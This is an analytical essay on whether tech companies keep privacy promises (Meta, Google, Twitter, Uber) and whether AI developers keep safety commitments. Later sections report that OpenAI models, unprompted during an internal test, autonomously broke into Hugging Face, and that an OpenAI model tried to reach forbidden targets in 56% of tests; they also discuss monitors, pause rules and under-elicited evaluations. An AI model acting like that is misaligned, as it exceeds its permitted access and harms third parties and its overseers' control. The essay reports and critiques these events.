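A jury ruled on some of the same conduct in 2026, after New Mexico refused to join 48 other states in settling similar allegations and took Meta to trial. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that jurors found in September that Meta had willfully broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 43,899,720 times. At a maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty could have reached about $219 billion. Judge Francis Mathew set it at $25 billion in October.

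Meta is appealing. Its lawyers called the state's evidence outdated and said that five years of gathering material had turned up only one other data breach, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). They also argued that the state had not proved any harm, and they proposed a penalty of $345 million to $3.45 billion, Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues* reported.

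The verdict is a finding rather than an allegation, which is rare in this field. But the 26 willful lies the jury identified concerned hate speech and misinformation as well as privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The $25 billion penalty therefore covers more than broken privacy promises. The jury also applied a state law on misleading statements, so it did not decide whether Facebook had violated the FTC's order.

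### Why a limit on the use of data is hard to keep

In 2021, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team wrote in an internal document about new privacy laws that the company could not confidently make commitments such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose". They wrote that they did not have "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how the company's systems used data. They compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake and asked how anyone could get the ink back into the bottle. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, obtained the document and reported on it in 2022.

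Facebook had already made such a commitment under the new order, which took effect in April 2020 and banned the use of security phone numbers for advertising. Following one number through a large company's systems shows why such a commitment is hard to keep. The example below is simplified and doesn't describe Facebook's actual tables.

1. A user types a phone number into a security page. The company knows the number is for security only because of the page on which the user entered it. The digits look the same as those of a number that another user put on a public profile.
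2. An overnight job copies the number to a data warehouse, where analysts work. To remove duplicates, another job merges security numbers and profile numbers into one table called "contact details". Unless somebody added a column for the source, the table no longer shows which numbers came from the security page.
3. An advertiser uploads its customers' phone numbers and asks to show them an advert. An engineer on the advertising team writes a program that looks for matches in the contact table. The engineer has never seen the security page and has no reason to think that the table contains anything forbidden.
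4. The program saves a list of matching users, without their numbers. Another team uses the list to train a model that predicts who will click on an advert. A search for phone numbers would now find nothing, although the security numbers have affected the adverts that people see.

Nobody in this story decided to break the promise. To keep it, the company would have had to record the data's permitted purpose on every copy and check it before every use, including uses invented years later. Suppose data from the security page reaches 200 tables, and staff label each one correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 labels are right is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

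Facebook did have some controls. It said the document left out the company's "extensive processes and controls" and that it was "simply inaccurate" to treat it as evidence of non-compliance. Two employees told Motherboard that Facebook did not have technical control over every piece of data, but that when people opted out of having certain data used for advertising, a flag travelled with the data to prevent that use. A company can protect one well-known field this way while lacking general control, so the document doesn't prove that Facebook was still advertising with security numbers in 2021. The document also argued for a large engineering investment, which was a reason to describe the problem starkly.

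In 2022, in a lawsuit over Cambridge Analytica, a court-appointed expert asked two experienced Facebook engineers where the company kept all the data it held on a user. According to The Intercept, which reported on the transcript, one replied that he didn't believe any single person could answer that, and that even a team would need considerable effort to find out. Meta responded that its systems were sophisticated and that nobody should be surprised if one engineer could not account for every piece of information. That is reasonable for one engineer, but it is more worrying that a team would also find it difficult.

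Meta has since described its attempts to solve the problem. Its engineers first used "point checks", code that tests whether a use is allowed when a program asks for the data. They combined these with data lineage, a map of which tables feed which others. Meta (2024) reported that the combination worked on a small scale but left staff with too many individual tables and programs to audit. The company then turned to information flow control, the idea behind its policy zones. A program that reads restricted data must pass the restriction on to whatever it produces, and the system can stop it from writing the result somewhere unrestricted.

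This would have prevented the failure in the example at step 2, but it brings other difficulties. Lucas Waye, a Meta engineer, listed several in a talk, *Policy Zones* (2025), including "label creep". If engineers restrict a whole table because one column is sensitive, everything derived from the table inherits the restriction. Eventually, data that nobody meant to protect becomes unusable, and teams start asking for exceptions. Somebody also has to decide when a result is harmless enough to release from the restriction. A count of the people who use the security feature is probably fine, but a list of their names isn't. Waye also named the difficulty of turning a legal restriction into code, and Meta's scale.

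According to Meta (2025), policy zones were in wide use by July 2025 in the systems that process data in bulk, and the company was still investing in making them easier for engineers to use. This is technical progress on the weakness that the 2021 document described. But Meta was still building a general way to keep such promises five years after an order had required it to keep one of them.

### The second order and the assessor's gaps

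The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the more demanding assessments that the 2020 order required. Its first report, covering the six months to 22 April 2021, found that the "key foundational elements" of an effective programme were in place, but listed gaps and weaknesses and concluded that "substantial additional work is required".

In May 2023 the FTC charged Facebook for the third time, relying partly on that report. The FTC said that the number of gaps in the privacy programme, and the seriousness of the worst ones, created substantial risks to the public. The gaps affected most of the programme, including privacy reviews, incident handling, data deletion and staff training. The FTC gave particular weight to weak supervision of outside developers, because the earlier trouble had started there. It redacted nearly all the details in the public version, so readers can see which parts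 of the programme had gaps but not how bad they were.

The FTC added two more specific allegations:

- In April 2018, shortly after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, Facebook announced that an app would lose access to a user's data if the person had not used it for 90 days. In some cases, developers continued to receive such data until mid-2020.
- Facebook told parents that children using Messenger Kids, its service for under-13s, could talk only to contacts their parents had approved. When a child on an Android device started a group chat, the app failed to check whether the others in it had approval to talk to one another. That fault lasted from June 2018 to July 2019. Two other faults let people add unapproved contacts to video calls.

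The agency asked to bar Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18. It also asked that Meta not release any new or modified product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps.

In a 179-page filing, Meta (2024) did not dispute that Protiviti had found gaps, but it denied that a gap was a violation. It argued that because the order requires the assessor to look for gaps, its drafters must have expected some. It added that Protiviti had called the programme "appropriately comprehensive" and had nowhere concluded that Meta had failed to set one up. Meta also argued that many of the gaps were failures to meet its own standards, which went beyond the order's requirements. For example, it had extended privacy training to interns and temporary workers, although the order mentioned only employees. One criticism concerned the monitoring of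 higher-risk developers, which Meta said it had until October 2021 to put in place, six months after the assessment period ended.

Meta also said it had fixed the problems to Protiviti's satisfaction, and that the FTC had filed its charges hours before FTC staff were due to hear about the newer findings. It said the Messenger Kids and 90-day faults were accidents that it had found, repaired and reported itself, and that the FTC had not identified any harm to users.

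Meta has a fair point about the timing of the coding errors. It had told the FTC about Messenger Kids before the 2019 settlement. That settlement resolved all claims under the 2012 order up to a set date, and most of the period in question fell before then. Courthouse News reported that even Alvaro Bedoya, a commissioner who voted to bring the action, expressed reservations because the company had fixed the errors before the 2020 order took effect.

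The argument about gaps is harder to judge. Meta's expert witnesses, a Harvard business professor and a former deputy attorney general, said that regular testing of any large compliance programme will find weaknesses, and that an assessor who finds none should be more worrying. PwC's favourable report supports them. But if gaps never count against a company, an assessor's findings can't show that it is breaking its order, and there is little point in having one. The severity of the gaps matters most, but the figures that would show it are blacked out in both sides' public filings.

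Meta's other main defence is that it has put a lot of money and staff into privacy. Meta (2025) reports spending more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, and its *Privacy progress update* reports that more than 3,000 people there work mainly on privacy. The programme is too large to be purely for show. But these figures measure effort rather than results, and some of that effort went on work that the 2020 order would have required anyway.

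No court or regulator has decided whether Meta broke the 2020 order. The parties have spent most of the time since 2023 arguing about who has the power to change it. Meta says a consent order can't be changed without the company's consent. FTC staff replied that the 2020 order is a revision of the 2012 one, which expressly allowed for later changes (FTC, 2024). In May 2025 an appeals court revived Meta's challenge after a lower court had dismissed it, according to MLex's *Meta's US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived* (2025). The lower court then paused the case for a time. In November 2026 Meta's lawyer was still telling a federal judge that his court, not the FTC, had oversight of the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

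### Google, Twitter and Uber

If the FTC was right, Google broke its promise sooner and more simply. Apple's Safari browser blocked most cookies from advertising networks by default. Cookies are small files that let a company recognise a browser when it visits another site. Google told Safari users that this default setting would keep them out of its targeted advertising, so they didn't need to do anything. But Safari made an exception for sites to which a user had submitted a form. Google's adverts contained an invisible form that the browser submitted without the user's involvement, and Safari then accepted Google's cookie. Jonathan Mayer, a researcher at Stanford, discovered the technique, and it became public in February 2012, four months after Google's consent order over Buzz became final.

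Google paid $22.5 million that August and denied liability. It said it had used the form to show features that signed-in users had asked for, and had not anticipated that Safari would then accept its other advertising cookies. It also pointed out that the FTC was relying on a 2009 help page, which it wrote before the order and before Apple changed how Safari handled cookies. On Google's own account, then, its engineers deliberately bypassed the block for one purpose, and nobody checked what else would follow or whether the help page was still true.

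Twitter's case closely resembles Facebook's. A 2011 order, issued after hackers twice gained administrative control of the service, barred Twitter from misleading people about how it protected their information. In 2022 the US government alleged that between May 2013 and September 2019 Twitter had asked people for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use them to reach those people. More than 140 million users had provided these details. Twitter paid $150 million. It had disclosed the problem itself in October 2019, saying it might have inadvertently used the data to match advertisers' customer lists.

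Twitter's disclosure came less than three months after the FTC accused Facebook of the same practice. Two large companies with different software and managers made the same mistake, which suggests that the cause was something ordinary about how such companies store contact details.

In November 2014, journalists reported that Uber employees could follow riders' movements with an internal tool called "God View", and that an executive had used it to look up a reporter's trips. Uber replied that it had a strict policy against looking at rider data without a legitimate business reason, and that it closely monitored access. In 2017, the FTC alleged that Uber built an automated monitoring system in December 2014 but stopped using it within a year, and that for more than nine months afterwards it rarely checked what staff looked at. Uber settled and said it had greatly strengthened its practices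 since 2014.

Uber had a working system and abandoned it, so technical difficulty can't explain this failure. Other companies have been accused of giving staff overly broad access to user data. The accusers include Peiter Zatko, formerly of Twitter, and Attaullah Baig, formerly of WhatsApp, whose former employers dispute their claims.

### Deliberate breach, neglect and inability

These cases can look alike from outside because the user receives the same false assurance in each, but they differ in what people inside the company knew and could have done.

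Proving that a company deliberately broke a privacy promise requires evidence that someone with authority knew about the promise and chose to break it. Uber's response to a 2016 hack is the clearest example. While the FTC was investigating the company's security, hackers stole the details of 57 million riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and keep quiet, and did not tell the FTC for about a year. In 2022 a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a crime. The FTC's allegation that revenue influenced how Facebook enforced its rules would be another example if proven.

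Neglect means that the company could have kept its promise with ordinary care. Uber's abandoned monitoring system and Google's outdated help page are examples. The faults in Messenger Kids probably are too, although even careful companies release software with bugs. The Android fault lasted a year in a product whose main selling point was that parents controlled the contacts, so one would expect Facebook to have tested whether group chats preserved that control.

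The 2021 document describes technical inability, which can excuse the engineer who used the wrong table but is a weaker excuse for the company. Facebook's engineers attributed the problem to open data systems and an open culture, which the company had chosen because they helped teams build quickly. A firm also makes a mistake when it promises something its systems can't enforce, whatever its engineers do later. Inability becomes neglect over time, and after an internal warning as clear as the one in 2021, managers could no longer say they did not know about the problem.

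This distinction matters for understanding why promises fail, though most of the FTC's allegations don't depend on it, since a company can deceive people without intending to. More privacy staff might have kept Uber's monitoring going, but they would have done little about a data warehouse whose contents could no longer be traced to their sources, and nothing about an executive who had decided to hide a breach.

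### Apps and websites in general

The four companies' cases illustrate how promises fail and show that a consent order and a large privacy department do not prevent every failure. The FTC chose these cases because something had already gone wrong, usually in public, so they can't tell us how often companies fail. All four companies are also far larger than most, and a company under a consent order has to look harder for its own mistakes.

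Computer scientists have tried to measure whether privacy promises are kept by comparing what large numbers of apps do with what their makers tell users. Sebastian Zimmeck and colleagues examined 1,035,853 Android apps in *MAPS* (2019). Their software searched each app's code for functions that collect or share personal data, such as a request for the phone's location. A second program, trained on policies labelled by people, checked whether the app's privacy policy mentioned the practice. Many apps had no policy at all, and 12.1% had at least one potential problem involving location.

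The word "potential" matters because either program can be wrong. An app may contain code that never runs, often in a third-party library, and a policy may disclose a practice in words that the software doesn't recognise. Benjamin Andow and colleagues reduced both problems in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2020). Their system, PoliCheck, used records of data that apps had sent while running and distinguished data going to the app's maker from data going to an advertising company. Up to 42.4% of 13,796 apps failed to disclose a flow of sensitive data or disclosed it incorrectly. When the researchers checked PoliCheck's judgements by hand, about 91% were right.

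The 12.1% and 42.4% don't show that matters grew worse in a year, because the two studies counted different practices in different apps. Later work has tested more specific statements:

- Simon Koch and colleagues tested Apple's privacy labels, on which developers declare what data their apps collect, in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022). They put invented personal data on iPhones, opened 1,687 apps without touching anything further and recorded what the apps sent. At least 276 apps, or 16%, sent data that the developer had not declared. Ordinary use would probably have revealed more.
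- Ahmed Bouhoula and colleagues examined about 97,000 websites popular in the European Union in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024). Among the sites that let visitors reject cookies, 65.4% probably collected their data after they had done so. The figure relies on software to guess what each cookie is for, which is why the researchers say "likely".

The website study comes closest to measuring broken promises, because a site with a "reject" button specifically offers visitors that choice. Even if the software had wrongly flagged a third of the sites it identified as violators, more than 40% of sites with a "reject" button would still be ignoring the visitor's choice.

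None of these methods can show what a company does with data once it has it. Researchers can see a phone number leave an app, but not whether the company later uses it for advertising. The studies would have missed Facebook's and Twitter's use of phone numbers given for security, which happened on the companies' own servers. They also include many small developers with no privacy staff, so their averages are a poor guide to a company like Meta.

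Interviews with developers suggest that neglect and ignorance explain many of the privacy problems that app scans find. In 2018, Irwin Reyes and colleagues showed that many of 5,855 popular free children's apps were potentially breaking US children's privacy law, mostly because of outside software libraries for advertising and analytics. Many of the libraries had a setting for children's apps, but most developers either did not use it or used it incorrectly. For *Developers Say the Darnedest Things* (2022), Noura Alomar and Serge Egelman surveyed 127 developers of children's apps and interviewed 27 about how they handled compliance. Most relied on the app stores to catch privacy problems, and many did not fully understand what data the libraries in their apps collected.

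In *Privacy by Designers* (2018), Irit Hadar and colleagues interviewed 27 software developers and found a different kind of misunderstanding. Many of the developers thought of privacy mainly as security, or keeping outsiders from stealing data. Waldman had noticed something similar. A developer who thinks this way may carefully encrypt a phone number and then pass it to the advertising team, since no outsider has seen it.

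The people in these studies volunteered to talk, and some may have played down what they knew. But Tianshi Li and colleagues reached a compatible result without interviews or surveys. They read 207 discussions of personal data on a Reddit forum for Android developers and found that people there seldom raised privacy on their own. The developers usually discussed it because a new law or Google rule had forced them to change an app.

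## Whether AI safety promises are followed in practice

A researcher can test a privacy promise by putting invented data on a phone and watching where it goes, but outsiders have no equivalent test for most AI safety promises. They can't see how well a developer guards its model weights or how much computing power it gives its safety researchers. People who score AI companies therefore usually start from what the companies publish, and can check only a few specific promises against events.

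### What companies can show

Wang and colleagues used public evidence up to the end of 2024 to score the signatories of the White House commitments on 30 indicators. OpenAI came first, earning a point on 25 of them (83.3%). Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, came last with four points (13.3%). The average was 53%.

Again, a company could score zero for something it had done if its documents didn't show it. One of OpenAI's zeros was for empowering its trust and safety teams. To earn that point, a company needed documents that identified such a team and indicated that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. OpenAI may have had a powerful team that it never described in public. It hadn't promised to describe one, because only the sixth of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish this kind of evidence.

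Securing model weights had the lowest average score of any commitment, 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points, so the companies that scored zero could probably disclose something without endangering anyone, though security may explain some of the silence.

Scores of one also need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, in many cases because they made no audio or image models.

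The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The members may be more careful, but they are also large developers with plenty of staff to write documentation, and the forum publishes guidance on carrying out safety commitments. If Meyer and Rowan were right about decoupling, a big company would probably have good documentation regardless of what its staff do every day.

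*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

These scores measure how much the companies promised, not whether they kept their promises. The second question is hard to answer partly because most of the frameworks in the study use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final say. Nobody can tell whether a company has broken a promise to consider something. OpenAI and Anthropic appear most often in the rest of this section partly because they made promises that outsiders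 could check.

The second scoring, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), used evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, with no fixed weights. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalised open models like its own, whose users can add the safety controls they need.

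A different panel might well have given different grades, so the facts that the Future of Life Institute collected are more useful. Some of them came from a survey that five of the companies answered. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged that it had no written policy requiring it to tell any outside body about a serious incident. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold.

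### Computing power and a skipped review

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that month. According to Tech Brew's summary, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned.

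The 20% and 2% figures may be shares of different totals, which would make the gap between them smaller than it looks. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing capacity it had in mid-2023, spread over four years, and didn't specify how much would come in the first year. If its capacity then grew fivefold, the whole promised amount would be only 4% of the new total. A team that received 1% or 2% early on could, on a generous reading, have been on schedule.

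That reading is much harder to defend after May 2024, when the team that was to receive the rest of the computing time no longer existed. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups. It could in principle count those groups' computing time towards the pledge, but only the company has the records that would show whether they used the promised amount.

When Leike left OpenAI, he complained publicly that it was putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, according to *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025). Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it, but he did not address the computing power. The charge therefore remains an allegation, though it is detailed and the fate of the team makes it plausible.

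None of this affected OpenAI's score in the study by Wang and colleagues, who excluded press reports and leaks so that all companies would face the same test. OpenAI had dissolved the team seven months before the study's cut-off date, but it still earned the point for advancing AI safety research because it had published such research. A company can deserve that point and still fall far short of a more demanding promise on the same subject.

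A case from India is better established because Microsoft eventually admitted the main facts. In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

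Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. It said the board approved them later.

The tests were small and took place before either company had signed the White House commitments, so the failure was in an internal policy. A release review only covers launches that someone submits, and here one company owned the model and the other owned the product. It is not publicly known whether the staff in charge of Bing forgot the board, thought a small test didn't count, or chose to bypass it. Microsoft's first denial suggests that its spokespeople did not know what the company had tested a year and a half earlier.

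### Late and missing documents

The Seoul commitments, agreed between companies and the UK and Republic of Korea governments, included a publicly checkable promise that each signatory would publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded that most of the 16 original signatories had not fully kept the promise, including Mistral, Meta and xAI.

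The "every part" test is strict and groups different failures together. Meta had published a framework that The Midas Project considered inadequate, Mistral had published nothing, and xAI had published a draft that applied only to future models it was not yet developing.

The clearest breaches are by companies that have not published a safety framework. Of the 20 companies that had signed by December 2025, 12 had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In the summer of 2026, about 16 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute still listed no framework for Mistral or for Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

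DeepSeek and Alibaba also had no framework, but they had never signed, so they broke no promise. This is a limitation of judging companies by whether they keep their word, since a company that promises nothing cannot fail.

xAI missed two deadlines. In its February draft it undertook to produce a final version within three months, by 10 May 2025. It did not, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported from The Midas Project's findings. The final framework appeared in August, six months after the Paris summit. Even then, publication settled less than one might hope. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute wrote in 2026 that xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

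Model cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, have also been delayed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card 22 days later, on 16 April. Google said that the March release was experimental and that it had planned to publish the card when the model became generally available.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments with this release. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers. The Seoul text sets no deadline for a model card. The White House commitments are slightly stricter, since they promise reports on "all new significant model public releases" with no exception for experiments, but they don't set a deadline either.

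Google probably did not break the letter of either pledge, but it did make them less useful. People were using the model for three weeks before outsiders could read how Google had tested it. A safety report is most valuable at release, when a serious gap in the testing might still lead the company to hold the model back.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August. The labels "experimental" and "not frontier" may both have been accurate, but in each case the company that owed the report also chose the label that delayed it or made it unnecessary.

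### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be, and each level required stronger safeguards. If a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready, the policy required Anthropic to pause training or hold back the release. This requirement applied regardless of what competitors did, except in an extreme emergency.

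A year later Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported that it had fallen short in a few places. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how and where to record changes to its provisional tests. In some evaluations, its testers could have improved the model's performance slightly with standard techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

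The last of them deserves the most attention. A test for dangerous abilities is supposed to find out what a determined user could get from a model, so a dangerous model can pass if the testers don't try as hard as that user would. Anthropic says the effect was small in this instance, but the same mistake near a threshold could lead a company to skip the safeguards altogether.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these lapses when nobody had accused it of them. But the disclosure is weak evidence of how well the company complies in general, because admitting to being three days late does a company little harm, and the public can't know whether it would admit to something worse.

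Anthropic has changed the policy more often than it has admitted breaking it. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic recorded the change in the policy's public list of revisions.

The third major version, released in February 2026, went much further and removed the unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still makes promises that outsiders can check, including regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, with outside review in some cases. But Time reported that Anthropic would delay development only if it both considered itself the leader of the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

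The company gave several reasons:

- If Anthropic stopped while less careful developers carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".
- The science of evaluation had turned out to be less clear-cut than the company had hoped. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, only that it might have.
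- Some safeguards required at the higher levels, such as security against the most capable governments, might be impossible for a single company to build.
- Governments had not followed with binding rules for everyone, as Anthropic had hoped they would.

The argument about competitors is serious, because keeping the promise could do harm if a pause by one firm only hands the lead to a more reckless one. But Anthropic knew about the competition when it made the promise in 2023, and a pledge to pause is worth something only if it holds when pausing hurts the company. In the pledge's second version, in October 2024, Anthropic already said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, and by 2026 this exception had more or less become the general policy.

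Taking the two texts together, I think the point about evaluations is stronger because it concerns something Anthropic could only learn by trying.

A company can't sensibly promise to stop at a line that its tests can't locate. But that uncertainty could equally be a reason to stop earlier and leave a margin for error, which would have required a much larger sacrifice from Anthropic.

Anthropic rewrote its commitment rather than broke it, in the terms used for privacy promises. It published the change and its reasons, as the Seoul text requires. The new policy is harder to reconcile with another part of that text. There, signatories commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for a company whose rivals are continuing.

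The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the retreat from pause pledges a "moving goalpost" and asked Anthropic to reverse its change. The retreat may also lead to others, because a developer that relaxes its rules in response to rivals gives those rivals another example to cite when relaxing their own. Stelling and colleagues had warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

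### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI kept a rule about halting, and in the summer of 2026 events tested it. Its Preparedness Framework rates dangerous abilities as "High" or "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
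2. Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for a cyberattack and carry it out from start to finish against well-defended targets.

If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards suitable for such a model. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes this wording in its account of the dispute that followed the Hugging Face attack in July. Two OpenAI models had carried out the attack during an internal test: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and a stronger model that it had not released.

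Several critics thought these models met the Critical definition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would add the required safeguards before continuing. Tyler Johnson, founder of The Midas Project, said a plain reading pointed to Critical because the models had worked on their own over a weekend, trying different lines of attack and chaining several unknown flaws together.

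Johnson also saw how OpenAI might disagree. The first condition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have included the most severe kind, which gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. One attack is also weak evidence about "many" systems. The critics have a better case under the second condition, since nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face and they worked out the route themselves. But that case still depends on whether the systems the models broke into count as well defended.

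OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

The two sides had already argued about the framework's wording in February, in a dispute that also involved California's SB 53. Critics said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity, without the required safeguards against a model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only when high cyber ability was combined with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown this second ability. After July, Johnson pointed out that the models in the attack had plainly shown that ability, and asked where the safeguards were.

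In August OpenAI announced several pauses, most of them partial:

- On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a new model that had played no part in the attack. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It told Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required it to slow down.
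- On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.
- On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.
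- On 1 September it formally rated Astra as Critical. In the same post it judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release, 25 days after its first warning.

OpenAI wrote that these pauses brought great cost and delays to its research, and it estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also gave its own flagship an alarming label just before launch. A framework kept purely for show would not have led a company to do these things, so the framework seems to have affected what OpenAI did on Astra.

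OpenAI's framework affected its work on Astra late, though. Before 7 August the company had not required monitoring for every use of Astra with tools, although it soon decided that the model was Critical. The framework also called for a halt to development, but OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It can defend this from the framework's text, because the halt lasts only until the company has "specified" suitable standards, so a developer that writes them quickly might hardly have to stop.

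The two-week pause is weaker evidence for the framework. OpenAI says it paused after the Hugging Face attack because it wanted time to strengthen its research systems, but an attack on another company would give any developer reason to stop and repair its systems, even without a framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI said the wider changes were not simply a reaction to the breach.

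The framework failed for the models that carried out the attack. OpenAI did not rate the unreleased model in any of its three posts, and has since deactivated it, according to Fortune (2026). If the model was Critical, OpenAI should have halted development before the attack. If it was High, the framework allowed development to continue on a model that could break into another company, and the threshold was in the wrong place.

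The attack happened inside OpenAI's research systems, where the safeguards on its public products were not running. OpenAI says in its defence that its retrospective tests show those safeguards would have prevented the attack. That may be true, and it would matter a great deal to customers, but OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not applied its monitoring to all training and other runs in which models used tools.

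Under the framework, a company tests a model, rates it and then applies the safeguards for that rating. This order was part of the problem, because the dangerous event in July happened during testing, before the safeguards were due to take effect. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had seen part of this weakness before OpenAI disclosed the attack. They had recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before deploying models broadly within the company.

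OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, whatever their rating. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI also published encouraging results for Astra. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the attack, and added targets that a model might be tempted to break into instead of doing its task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach these targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a separate test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for Sol. Other defences have to catch the remaining 8.5%. These are OpenAI's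 own tests, and a model may behave better in a situation built to resemble a known failure than in one that nobody expected.

Accounts also differed on who was applying the framework during these weeks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

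OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios. It has good reason to, since the old text did not cover the way the July attack happened, but the revision also comes within weeks of the first model reaching the highest level. Readers will have to compare the two texts to see whether the new version turns the August controls into permanent requirements or moves the threshold so that the next model like Astra does not trigger a halt.

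## Whether releasing fast causes broken commitments

David Robinson thought that OpenAI was releasing products too quickly to take enough care. Many outsiders also blame speed for the company's troubles, as others once did for Facebook's. The explanation is plausible but hard to test. Nearly all the companies in this field release quickly, so there are few slow ones to compare them with. Critics can also usually find signs of haste at any company that has just had an accident.

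### How haste could weaken a promise

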